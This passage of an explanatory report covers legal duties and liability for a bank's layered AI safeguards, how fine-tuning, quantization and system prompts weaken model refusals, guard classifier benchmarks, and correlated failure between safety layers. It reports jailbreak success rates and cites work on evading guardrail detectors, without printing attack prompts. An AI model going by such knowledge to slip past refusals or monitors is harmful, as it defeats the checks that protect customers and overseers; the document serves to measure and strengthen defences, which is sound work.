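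The 2026 amendments strengthened the original provider's duty to help a company that takes over its role. The original provider must supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and "failure modes", and allow access for testing. A deployer would need similar information and access to find out why two layers miss the same requests. But a seller can avoid the duty by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. And because the duty applies to providers of AI systems, it may not help a bank that has downloaded only a model.

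A separate rule, which does cover models, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. *Recital 89* explains that developers of open-source tools should not have this duty unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The developer of gpt-oss would therefore need an agreement with the bank, but the developer of a small open-source guard classifier would not. This requirement seems hard to apply to a model with millions of downloads, whose developer may not know who is using it. It is also unclear whether the exemption would cover a classifier like gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI built from a general-purpose model.

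*Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, would give the bank further duties as the deployer of a high-risk system. The bank would have to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the bank had reason to think the system presented a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it would have to stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. It would also have to tell applicants that it was using AI to assess them. Because the bank built the system, it would also be the provider that receives its own report, and the model's developer might not hear about the problem.

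Article 26 makes an exception for banks and other financial institutions. They meet the duty to monitor the system by following the governance rules in financial services law, and they keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

### What banking supervisors require

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2554) is one of the EU's main technology laws for banks. It is binding and has applied since January 2025. National supervisors enforce it, together with the European Central Bank for the largest banks in the euro area. DORA makes a bank's management ultimately responsible for risks from the bank's technology.

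If the bank rents a hosted model, DORA's rules on outside suppliers will usually apply. The bank remains fully responsible for following the law, even when a supplier causes a problem. Its contract must cover matters such as security and help during an incident. If the model supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs a plan for leaving the service and the right to inspect and audit the supplier.

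These rules fit a downloaded model less well. DORA defines a technology service as one supplied on an ongoing basis, and a developer that only publishes weights doesn't seem to supply one. The bank would then have no supplier to audit, but it would still have to manage the risk as part of its own technology. At least once a year, DORA requires the bank to test any system that supports a critical or important function, so a bank that hosts the model itself takes over testing that it might otherwise have demanded from a supplier.

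### The new EU rules on product liability

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but people who suffer harm usually need another law to claim compensation. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Victims will sue under their own country's law implementing the directive. They must prove that a product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

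The directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. According to a recital, this includes AI systems. The bank would probably count as the manufacturer of its assistant, since it developed the software and offers it under its own name. If the bank launched the assistant before the December date, the 1985 directive, which does not mention software, applies instead.

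Many of the harms in the bank example would still fall outside the directive. Suppose a fraudster gets the assistant to write a convincing fake message from the bank, and a recipient sends the fraudster €5,000. The victim cannot claim for this loss under the directive, which covers only death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. The victim would have to rely on other law, such as the rules on payment fraud or negligence. A customer whose mental health suffered because of the assistant's advice might have a claim, although the bank could argue that the advice was information, which the directive does not count as a product.

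The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a commercial product, the company is liable for defects in the software, and the original developer is not. A bank that uses a volunteer project's guard classifier could therefore be liable for a flaw that the volunteers introduced.

It is less clear whether OpenAI or Alibaba could use this exemption. A recital describes open-source software as having openly shared source code that people can freely use, change and redistribute. Apache 2.0 grants those freedoms, but a developer that publishes only the weights has not shared the training code. Kimi K3's licence adds commercial restrictions, so its developer has a weaker claim to the exemption. The developer must also act outside a commercial activity. Under the directive, charging a price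 makes the supply commercial, but the directive does not settle whether a company acts commercially when it gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services.

The same release could have a provider under the AI Act but no liable manufacturer under the directive. The Commission's guidelines treat the first upload of a model to a public site as placing it on the market. The directive's recitals generally do not treat uploading open-source software that way, unless the upload is part of a commercial activity.

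If a developer does fall under the directive, its "as is" licence will not protect it from an injured customer's claim, because companies can't exclude this liability by contract. The developer could be liable for a defective model, and the bank for the assistant that contains it. If both are liable, the customer can claim the full amount from either. So when the model doesn't refuse a request and the bank's classifier doesn't catch it either, the customer doesn't have to work out how much each layer contributed to the harm. The developer can defend itself by showing that the fault lay in the design of the bank's assistant rather than in the model.

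Records of what each layer did could be important in such a case. If a victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the bank to disclose relevant evidence. If the bank does not, the court must presume that the assistant was defective, although the bank can try to prove otherwise. The same presumption applies if the assistant broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the AI Act could therefore lead to compensation as well as a fine.

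### The United States

The US has no equivalent of the AI Act. Slaughter and May describes the federal approach as lighter and mentions a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to frontier models before release. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights without restricting the weights at that time. The recommendation created no duties for developers or deployers.

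California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It covers open and closed models, but a bank that only runs one has no duties under it. Under another California law that took effect that month, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend against a lawsuit for harm by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or that someone else was partly at fault.

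Most claims for compensation would depend on the ordinary liability law of each state. A victim suing for negligence has to show that the developer or deployer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A bank that ran an open-weight model without testing its refusals might struggle to defend that choice if the developer's model card had warned that extra protections could be necessary. A product liability claim depends instead on whether the product was defectively designed or lacked adequate warnings. As in the EU, victims usually cannot use product liability to recover purely financial losses.

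*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in a Florida federal court, shows how such claims might work. A mother sued Google and the company behind a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 the judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design to go ahead, along with a claim that Google was liable as a component maker because it had allegedly contributed to the underlying model. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court decided whether these claims were right.

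A developer that publishes weights for anyone to download is less closely connected to the final product than Google was alleged to be. Under traditional US rules, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into a product that was defective. Courts have not settled whether a model is a product, whether a developer that gives one away counts as a seller, or whether weak refusals are a defect when the developer has told deployers to add guardrails.

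They may also have to decide how to divide blame when the model and the bank's classifier both fail to stop a harmful request. In some states, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. A victim there could lose part of the compensation if the developer was partly responsible for the failure but not legally liable.

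## Measuring the model's refusals and each classifier on their own

If the bank has to show a court or a supervisor that its safeguards were reasonable, it will need to know how often each one fails. The developer's published scores describe the model as released, but the version on the bank's servers may differ. The bank may have fine-tuned the model on its own data, compressed it to run on fewer chips and written a system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. Each of these changes can affect how often the model refuses.

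### Fine-tuning

*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals. The study fine-tuned four open models on harmless data from up to five fields, then measured how often each model refused harmful requests, averaged across seven benchmarks. The table shows the average refusal rate before fine-tuning and the change afterwards, in percentage points. A dash marks a combination the study did not test.

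| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

The type of fine-tuning data poorly predicts how much a model's refusals will weaken. Fine-tuning on code left Llama-3.2-3B refusing only 14% of harmful requests but barely affected Qwen3-4B. The measured refusal rate also depends on the benchmark. After medical fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 80% of the requests in one benchmark and 22% in another.

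These models are small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, but larger ones have the same problem. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights gave substantially more harmful answers after fine-tuning on harmless data.

Fine-tuning by a developer can also have mixed effects. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares gpt-oss with gpt-oss-safeguard, the classifier built from it, as chat assistants, though OpenAI advises against using the classifier this way. At the smaller size, the classifier gave safe answers less often than gpt-oss in difficult conversations about violent wrongdoing (66% versus 74%), but more often in conversations about sexual content involving minors (97% versus 87%).

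*DataShield* (2026) looked for the cause in models' activations, the numbers they compute while reading a request. After harmless fine-tuning, the activations for harmful and harmless requests still formed clearly separate groups, but the models were more likely to comply with the harmful ones. An activation probe might therefore still work after refusals have weakened, though the bank would have to retest it.

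General benchmarks can also miss failures that matter to a particular business. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, which raised its decision-quality score from 0.34 to 0.52. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but it no longer refused any prompts designed to elicit unfair lending, and 96% of its answers to them justified decisions with characteristics such as sex or religion. The original model already did poorly, refusing 8% of these prompts and giving biased answers 67% of the time. The fair-lending percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 24, so the test may have used only 24 prompts, too few for the exact figures to mean much.

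A deployer can sometimes restore part of the refusal behavior that fine-tuning removed. In a medical example from the same work, a patch to the weights that took about four seconds to apply raised the refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0%, compared with 87.0% before fine-tuning. With a stronger, uncalibrated patch, the model refused only 13.5% of requests.

### Compression

Developers usually release each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits, so a 4-bit copy needs about a quarter of the memory. Teams often check that the smaller model still gives good answers and assume that it still refuses the requests the original refused.

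*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this assumption on 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, answer quality stayed about the same or improved while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. The worst was a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.

Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave 400 jailbreak prompts to Llama-3.2-3B and to a 4-bit copy. The original complied with 45.0% and the copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B became more compliant after compression, but only in a test that supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. Qwen3-4B showed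 no significant change in either test.

To test whether any errors of this size would have the same effects, Kaya added random errors as large as the rounding errors. Their average effect was close to zero, whereas scaling up the real rounding errors changed behaviour more. The effect on refusals therefore depends on how the weights of a particular copy were rounded, which helps explain why studies disagree. For example, Kadadekar found that Llama 3.2 3B refused about 21 points less often after GPTQ compression, while Kaya's GPTQ copy of the same model complied with jailbreaks 5 points less often. The two studies also used different prompts, so rounding may not account for the whole difference.

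A bank with enough memory should prefer an 8-bit copy. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies changed its rate significantly, and Kadadekar's changed theirs by less than 3 points. In one of Kaya's tests, 3% to 10% of prompts still got a different verdict from the 8-bit copy, but the changes in each direction roughly cancelled out.

The software that runs a model also keeps a cache of its calculations on the text so far, and deployers sometimes compress this too. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that an 8-bit cache lowered refusal rates by less than 2 percentage points in six models, while a 2-bit cache cut Gemma-2-9B's from 73% to 13%. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, yet the model complied with a fifth of the requests it had previously refused. The refusal rate can therefore stay almost the same while the set of requests that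 get through changes. If the bank has measured which of the model's misses its classifier catches, it will have to repeat that measurement after compressing the model or its cache.

### The system prompt

A deployer can change the system prompt in minutes. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested whether a prompt helps a model separate harmful requests from harmless ones or only makes it refuse more of both. They tested 13 models with prompts that set eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing anything dangerous or asking for clarification.

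Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, F the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means refusals separate the two groups better. A lower c means the model refuses more readily, whether or not the request is harmful.

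Average c fell from 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering to 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing, and it fell for every model. The changes in d′ were smaller and less consistent. More precise instructions also lowered c without reliably raising d′.

For a model with a d′ of 2.4, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82%, and false refusals from about 4.0% to 6.7%. At those rates, the bank would stop about 74 more harmful requests a month and turn away almost 27,000 more harmless ones. The second number would probably be smaller in practice, since the harmless requests in the study contained wording that looked dangerous. These estimates are also uncertain because an AI judge labelled the answers, and a human checker agreed with only 69% of a sample of its labels.

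A well-written system prompt can still help. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a new system prompt reduced a Qwen3.5 model's compliance from 59% to 46% on harmful requests framed as logical arguments. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that a safety instruction helped three models avoid harmful answers when they had to infer a user's aim from a long text, but its effect on legitimate requests varied. The bank should therefore test both harmful and harmless requests after every edit to the system prompt, even one that changes only the assistant's tone.

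### Designing a refusal test

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request but failed in 98–100% of cases under adversarial testing. The bank therefore needs separate refusal rates for direct requests and jailbreaks, along with a false refusal rate for harmless requests. A single average would depend mainly on how many jailbreaks the test included.

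The bank also has to decide what counts as a failure. A model can respond to a dangerous question with safe advice, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tracked compliance and harmfulness during fine-tuning and found that, in a small Llama model, they often moved in opposite directions. For the bank, the more useful measure is whether the answer would help someone commit fraud.

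AI judges make this measurement cheaper, but their labels need checking. In Kaya's study, an AI judge labeled 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers as harmful, while human labelers put the figure at 38%. Many of the disagreements were over answers that the test cut off just as the model began to comply. If the bank uses an AI judge, its fraud staff should also label a sample of the same answers.

The number of test requests also matters. If the model refuses all 100 harmful requests in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would answer about 30 of the bank's 1,000 harmful requests each month. To lower the upper limit to 1%, the model must refuse all of about 300 test requests, and those requests must resemble what real fraudsters send.

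When comparing two versions of a model, the bank should give both the same requests and count the ones where the outcomes differ. Of the 400 prompts in Kaya's jailbreak test, the original Llama complied with 54 that the 4-bit copy did not, and the copy complied with 13 that the original did not. The difference of 41 prompts accounts for the 10-point drop. A split this uneven would almost never arise by chance.

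### Trained guards and guards that read a policy

Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are trained guards, which are ordinary language models that developers have trained on large sets of examples to label text. According to *TRACE* (2026), WildGuard learned from about 87,000 examples and Qwen3Guard from about 1.2 million. The deployer gets a quick answer, but the guard's definition of "harmful" comes largely from those examples.

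Some trained guards leave part of that decision to the deployer. According to Mozilla's documentation page *Qwen3Guard*, the classifier labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. The deployer can block controversial text (strict mode) or allow it (loose mode). Neither mode is always more accurate. Researchers often compare guards by their F1 score, which combines recall (the share of harmful texts a guard catches) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct). On harmful answers, strict mode had a higher F1 score in *RealGuard* (2026), while loose mode had a slightly higher one in *FinGuard* (2026), which used different benchmarks.

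OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead reasons about whether a text breaks the deployer's written policy, which the bank can edit without retraining the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, deployers can see the model's reasoning and set how much reasoning it does. Seeing the reasoning helps staff find badly worded rules, although OpenAI warns that it can include policy content that the model made up.

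Applying several policies at once remains difficult. In OpenAI's internal test, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard labelled 46.3% of texts correctly under every policy it received, slightly more than the company's gpt-5-thinking (43.2%). A single wrong label made the whole answer incorrect, so this figure is a poor measure of accuracy on any one policy. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better, and that reasoning takes time and computing power.

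The two types increasingly overlap. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* describes a trained guard that accepts custom policies and lets the deployer turn its reasoning on or off.

The bank could also use a guard trained for finance. FinGuard scored 87.7 on credit violations and lending fraud, while a general Qwen model many times its size scored 75.8. But on general harmful requests, FinGuard scored 81.0, below the 86.8 that Qwen3Guard scored in strict mode. FinGuard might be useful alongside a general guard, but probably not as a replacement.

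The problem described earlier also arises when the bank fine-tunes a guard on its own examples. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) found that fine-tuning a guard model on harmless data raised the share of successful attacks from 9.2% to 17.1%. The bank should therefore retest a guard on general harms after fine-tuning it on payslips.

### Checking inputs, outputs or both

An input check can stop a request before the bank uses any compute to generate an answer, and it can run while the main model is starting work. It is also the bank's only chance to block an attack before the model reads it. But the guard has to predict what the model will do with the request.

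An output check sees the actual answer, so it can catch harmful text that follows from an innocent-looking question, though it may delay the answer. Judging answers can also be harder than judging requests, as these recall figures from RealGuard suggest:

| Guard | Harmful requests caught | Harmful answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 63.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 63.6% | 52.5% |
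| WildGuard 7B | 90.5% | 72.3% |

The two columns use different benchmarks, so part of the gap may come from the choice of examples. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) offers another explanation. In one benchmark, jailbreaks were easy to recognise from the request, but the harmful answers they produced were hard to spot.

The bank has good reason to use both checks because its assistant takes in untrusted material such as pasted emails and can also write convincing messages. If it can run only one, an output check suits a service where the main danger is what the model writes, while an input check suits one that must keep malicious instructions from reaching the model. WildGuard can also label refusals, and it identified 97.7% of them in RealGuard's tests, so the bank could use it to record which requests the model declined.

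### Comparing guards

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares current guards on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards, sponsored the comparison, though Artificial Analysis says it worked independently. Artificial Analysis measured each guard's recall and the share of safe requests it allowed. It also timed the guards on 450 prompts, running all but one on similar hardware. It found no single best guard, because some caught more harmful requests while others blocked fewer safe ones. It recommends high recall for services where missing a harmful request would be serious, and fewer false positives for everyday chat. The comparison covers only requests, so it doesn't show which guard would best check outputs.

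*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) gives figures for both kinds of error and for delay. Its authors built one of the fifteen guards they tested, so they have a conflict of interest in ranking them. The following results come from two of their test sets, Robust-in and Robust-out, and exclude their own guard.

| Guard | False positives / misses, Robust-in | False positives / misses, Robust-out | Median delay |
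|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 13% / 27% | 18% / 51% | 21 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8% / 38% | 1% / 66% | 63 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 24% / 16% | 5% / 69% | 86 ms |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | 7% / 39% | 0% / 42% | 243 ms |

Llama Guard 4 missed the fewest harmful texts in one set and the most in the other. A bank that chose it for its 16% miss rate could find that it performs worse on different text. A larger guard is not always better. Among the 14 open guards in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a Qwen guard with 4 billion weights had the highest recall (84%), ahead of Llama Guard with 12 billion and gpt-oss-safeguard with 20 billion.

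Delay can also be used to estimate cost roughly. If the bank checked its million monthly requests one after another, the 63-millisecond guard would need about 18 hours of computing and the 243-millisecond guard about 68. If a suitable chip costs $3 an hour to run, that comes to about $53 or $203 a month. But customers expect answers at any hour, so the bank would keep the chip running all month, for about $2,160 with either guard. The slower guard would cost more only if it needed extra chips at busy times.

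None of these comparisons includes a determined attacker. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) evaded six detection systems, in some cases completely, in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*.

### Setting the threshold

*How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) says that many teams use a classifier's default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. The bank can choose a better threshold by starting from the number of false positives it can tolerate.

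Suppose the bank decides to flag at most 1% of harmless requests. It takes a random sample of 20,000 past requests, scores them with the classifier and ranks them from highest to lowest. If all of them were harmless, a threshold just below the 200th score would flag 1%. But about 20 of them will be harmful, and many of those should be near the top. Staff should therefore read the few hundred highest-scoring requests and remove the harmful ones before setting the threshold.

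The bank should then check the threshold on a new sample, because it fitted the threshold to the requests in the first one. With 20,000 harmless requests and a true rate of 1%, the measured rate could range from about 0.86% to 1.14% by chance alone. For a target of 0.1%, only about 20 requests would determine the threshold, so the bank would need a much larger sample.

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and it cannot be measured on harmless traffic. The bank has to test the classifier at the chosen threshold on harmful examples, such as past fraud attempts and test requests written by its staff. If recall is too low, the bank can accept more false positives or find a better classifier. A threshold that works on one kind of text may fail on another, so the bank should set separate thresholds for requests and answers, and repeat the work when its traffic changes.

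Some guards return a label such as "unsafe" rather than a score. The bank can often recover a score from the probability the guard assigns to that label. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the bank can also reword the policy and measure both error rates again.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the threshold that the bank chose gives a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. Of the 1,000 harmful requests each month, the classifier flags 800. Of the 999,000 harmless ones, it flags 9,990. The share of flags that are correct is therefore:

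800 ÷ (800 + 9,990) ≈ 7%

So about 13 in every 14 flags concern an innocent customer.

This effect is hard to see in benchmarks because harmful examples make up a much larger share of them than of ordinary traffic. HaloGuard 2.0 reports that a small input guard had a recall of 90.5%, a false positive rate of 4.3% and a precision of 91.8%. Those figures would fit a benchmark in which roughly a third of the prompts were harmful. With the same error rates on the bank's traffic, the guard would flag 905 harmful requests and about 43,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

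If the bank's staff spent two minutes on each of the 10,790 flags from the first classifier, they would need about 360 hours a month. Blocking every flagged request would avoid that work but wrongly refuse 9,990 requests. A slower second check could clear many of these requests before the bank refuses them. Suspending an account should require more evidence than one flag. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the bank would have to lower the false positive rate to about 0.08%.

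### Why the scores cannot be multiplied

Suppose the bank also finds that the model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and the classifier catches 80%. The bank can multiply the two miss rates, 10% and 20%, only if the model and the classifier fail independently. In that case, 2% of harmful requests, or 20 a month, would get past both.

This calculation assumes that the classifier catches 80% of the 100 requests the model answers. But the 80% figure came from all harmful requests, including many obvious ones the model would have refused anyway. If the 100 are mostly jailbreaks or politely worded fraud, the classifier might catch only 30 and let 70 through. A developer's published refusal rate and a guard's published recall usually come from different prompts, so nobody can use them to see which requests get past both layers. To test the assumption, the bank has to run the same harmful requests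 through both layers, record each result, and calculate the classifier's recall on the requests the model answers.

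## Calculating how often dependent layers fail together

With miss rates of 10% for the model and 20% for the classifier, the bank would let through 20 harmful requests a month if the two layers failed independently. Independence requires the classifier to miss 20% of the harmful requests the model answers and 20% of those the model refuses.

### The exact formula for two layers

If the layers are not independent, the bank needs one more number, the failure correlation φ (phi). It measures how strongly the two layers' misses fall on the same requests, and a value of 0 means no association. With p₁ and p₂ as the two miss rates, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact result:

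joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the joint miss rate if the layers fail independently, and the second adjusts it for the correlation between their failures. For the bank, the square root is 0.12. If φ is 0.4, the joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 6.8%, so 68 harmful requests a month get past both layers instead of 20.

| | Classifier misses | Classifier catches | Total |
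|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers | 68 | 32 | 100 |
| Model refuses | 132 | 768 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The classifier catches 80% of all harmful requests but only 32% of those the model answers. It still stops 32 harmful answers a month, and Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that a positive correlation does not make a second layer pointless.

No more than 100 requests can get past both layers, because the model refuses the other 900. The joint miss rate therefore cannot exceed 10%, which it reaches when φ is about 0.67. In general, if p₁ is the smaller miss rate, the highest possible φ is √(p₁(1 − p₂) ÷ (p₂(1 − p₁))). *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports φ next to this maximum, which is sensible because the maximum shows how to read φ. For the bank, a φ of 0.6, which may sound moderate, would mean that 92 of the possible 100 requests got through.

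The formula works only if both layers evaluate the same requests, so it doesn't apply when one layer rewrites a request before passing it to the next.

When the layers make the same errors, more harmful requests get through but fewer harmless ones are refused, because a harmless request goes unanswered if either layer stops it. Suppose the model refuses 4% of harmless requests and the bank blocks the 1% that the classifier flags. If these errors are independent, about 49,600 of the 999,000 harmless requests get no answer. If the classifier flags only requests that the model would refuse anyway, the number falls to about 40,000.

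### Why hard requests make layers fail together

Two layers can fail together even if they share no code, training data or developer. Suppose 90% of the harmful requests the bank receives are plain, such as a direct demand for a forged payslip, and 10% are hard, such as a polite request that hides its purpose. Suppose also that the layers fail independently within each group.

| Requests | Number | Model answers | Classifier misses | Get past both |
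|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 900 | 2% | 12% | 2.2 |
| Hard | 100 | 82% | 92% | 75.4 |
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 77.6 |

The overall miss rates are still 10% and 20%, but 7.8% of requests get past both layers, almost four times the 2% obtained by multiplying those rates, and φ is 0.48. An engineer who saw only the bottom row might search for a flaw common to both layers, but they fail together only because the same requests are hard for both.

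At NASA, Eckhardt and Lee worked out the theory behind this effect in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They were studying N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer takes a majority vote of the results. Writing several versions used to be expensive, but language models have made it cheaper, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again.

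Eckhardt and Lee imagined choosing programs at random from all those that programmers might write for a task. Let θ(x) be the share of these programs that would fail on input x, in other words the difficulty of x. Two programs chosen independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. Programs written by teams that never communicate will therefore still tend to fail together.

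The effect can be large even when no input is very difficult. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen programs to reach that target.

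This theory describes the average over many possible pairs of programs. Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular programs may happen to fail on entirely different inputs. The bank therefore has reason to doubt the result of multiplying its two layers' miss rates, but it cannot use the theory to calculate their actual joint miss rate.

### Deliberately different designs

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to programs that come from different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

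P(both fail) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. In the payslip example, the covariance is 0.0576, which accounts for the whole difference between 2% and 7.8%.

Suppose the bank replaces its classifier with one trained on politely worded fraud, which misses 22% of plain requests but only 2% of hard ones, so its overall miss rate is still 20%. About 4 plain and 2 hard requests a month now get past both layers, for a joint miss rate of 0.56%. That is lower than the 2% expected from independent layers because the new classifier catches nearly all of the hard requests, which the model is more likely to miss.

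A less accurate classifier could also be a good choice. One that missed 40% of plain requests and 10% of hard ones would miss 37% overall, but only about 15 requests a month would get past both layers, compared with 78 for the original classifier.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) warn in *Modelling software design diversity* that a second design can fail on different cases from the first and still fail so often that two programs built by the better method would have been safer. They also see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. The bank could claim one only after measuring both layers on the same requests.

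### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at universities in Virginia and California to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each version first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same errors from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

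The versions were individually very reliable, failing on 0.07% of cases on average, and six never failed. But more than one version failed in 1,255 cases, whereas their individual failure rates would give about 127 such cases if they failed independently. The gap was about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

Some pairs' failures overlapped almost completely. One version from Virginia failed 323 times, and a version from California failed in all of those cases. A system that needed only one of the two to be right would have been no more reliable than the California version's partner alone. Another Virginia version failed together with the same California version 325 times, though only about 2 joint failures would be expected if they failed independently. Yet φ for that pair is only about 0.22. When failures are rare, even a modest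 φ can mean a joint failure rate more than a hundred times the product of the separate failure rates.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. For example, more than one overlooked a way in which three points can lie on a straight line. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment. They called it a casual classroom exercise with a small program, too little testing and no required development standards. They also pointed to their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which versions rarely contained identical faults.

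In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted the wrong thing, because independence concerns failures on the same input, and two different faults can cause those. They added that the UCLA specification prescribed much of the design, which left programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, had also found dependent failures.

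The reply is convincing on the main point because the critics had no published test in which independence held. It does not settle how strongly failures would be correlated in large, professionally written programs, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had tested.

Their results also show that redundancy helped. Groups of three versions that took a majority vote failed on an average of 0.004% of cases, compared with 0.07% for single versions. If the versions had failed independently, the groups' rate would have been about 0.0001%. Littlewood and colleagues point out, however, that some groups of three did worse than some single versions. Similarly, a bank that buys a second layer because layers help on average could still end up with a pair that fails together more often than most.

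### When one fault disables several layers

In the examples so far, each layer runs properly but misjudges a request. Layers can also stop working because of a fault they share, such as a failed server or a bad software update. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that such failures can cancel the benefit of redundancy and credit the nuclear industry with leading work on methods for analysing them.

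The simplest of these methods uses the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables the other components too. Suppose the bank's input and output classifiers are each out of action 1% of the time, and the bank's software lets text through unchecked when a classifier does not respond. If q is that 1% and β is 10%, then:

P(both down) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)² = 0.1% + 0.0081% ≈ 0.108%

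In a 30-day month, both classifiers would be down at the same time for about 47 minutes. Independence would predict about 4.

Adding a third classifier with the same weakness would shorten the overlap only to about 43 minutes, because the shared faults would disable it too. The bank would do better to keep two classifiers and halve β, for instance by moving one to a separate server and updating them on different days. That would reduce the overlap to about 25 minutes.

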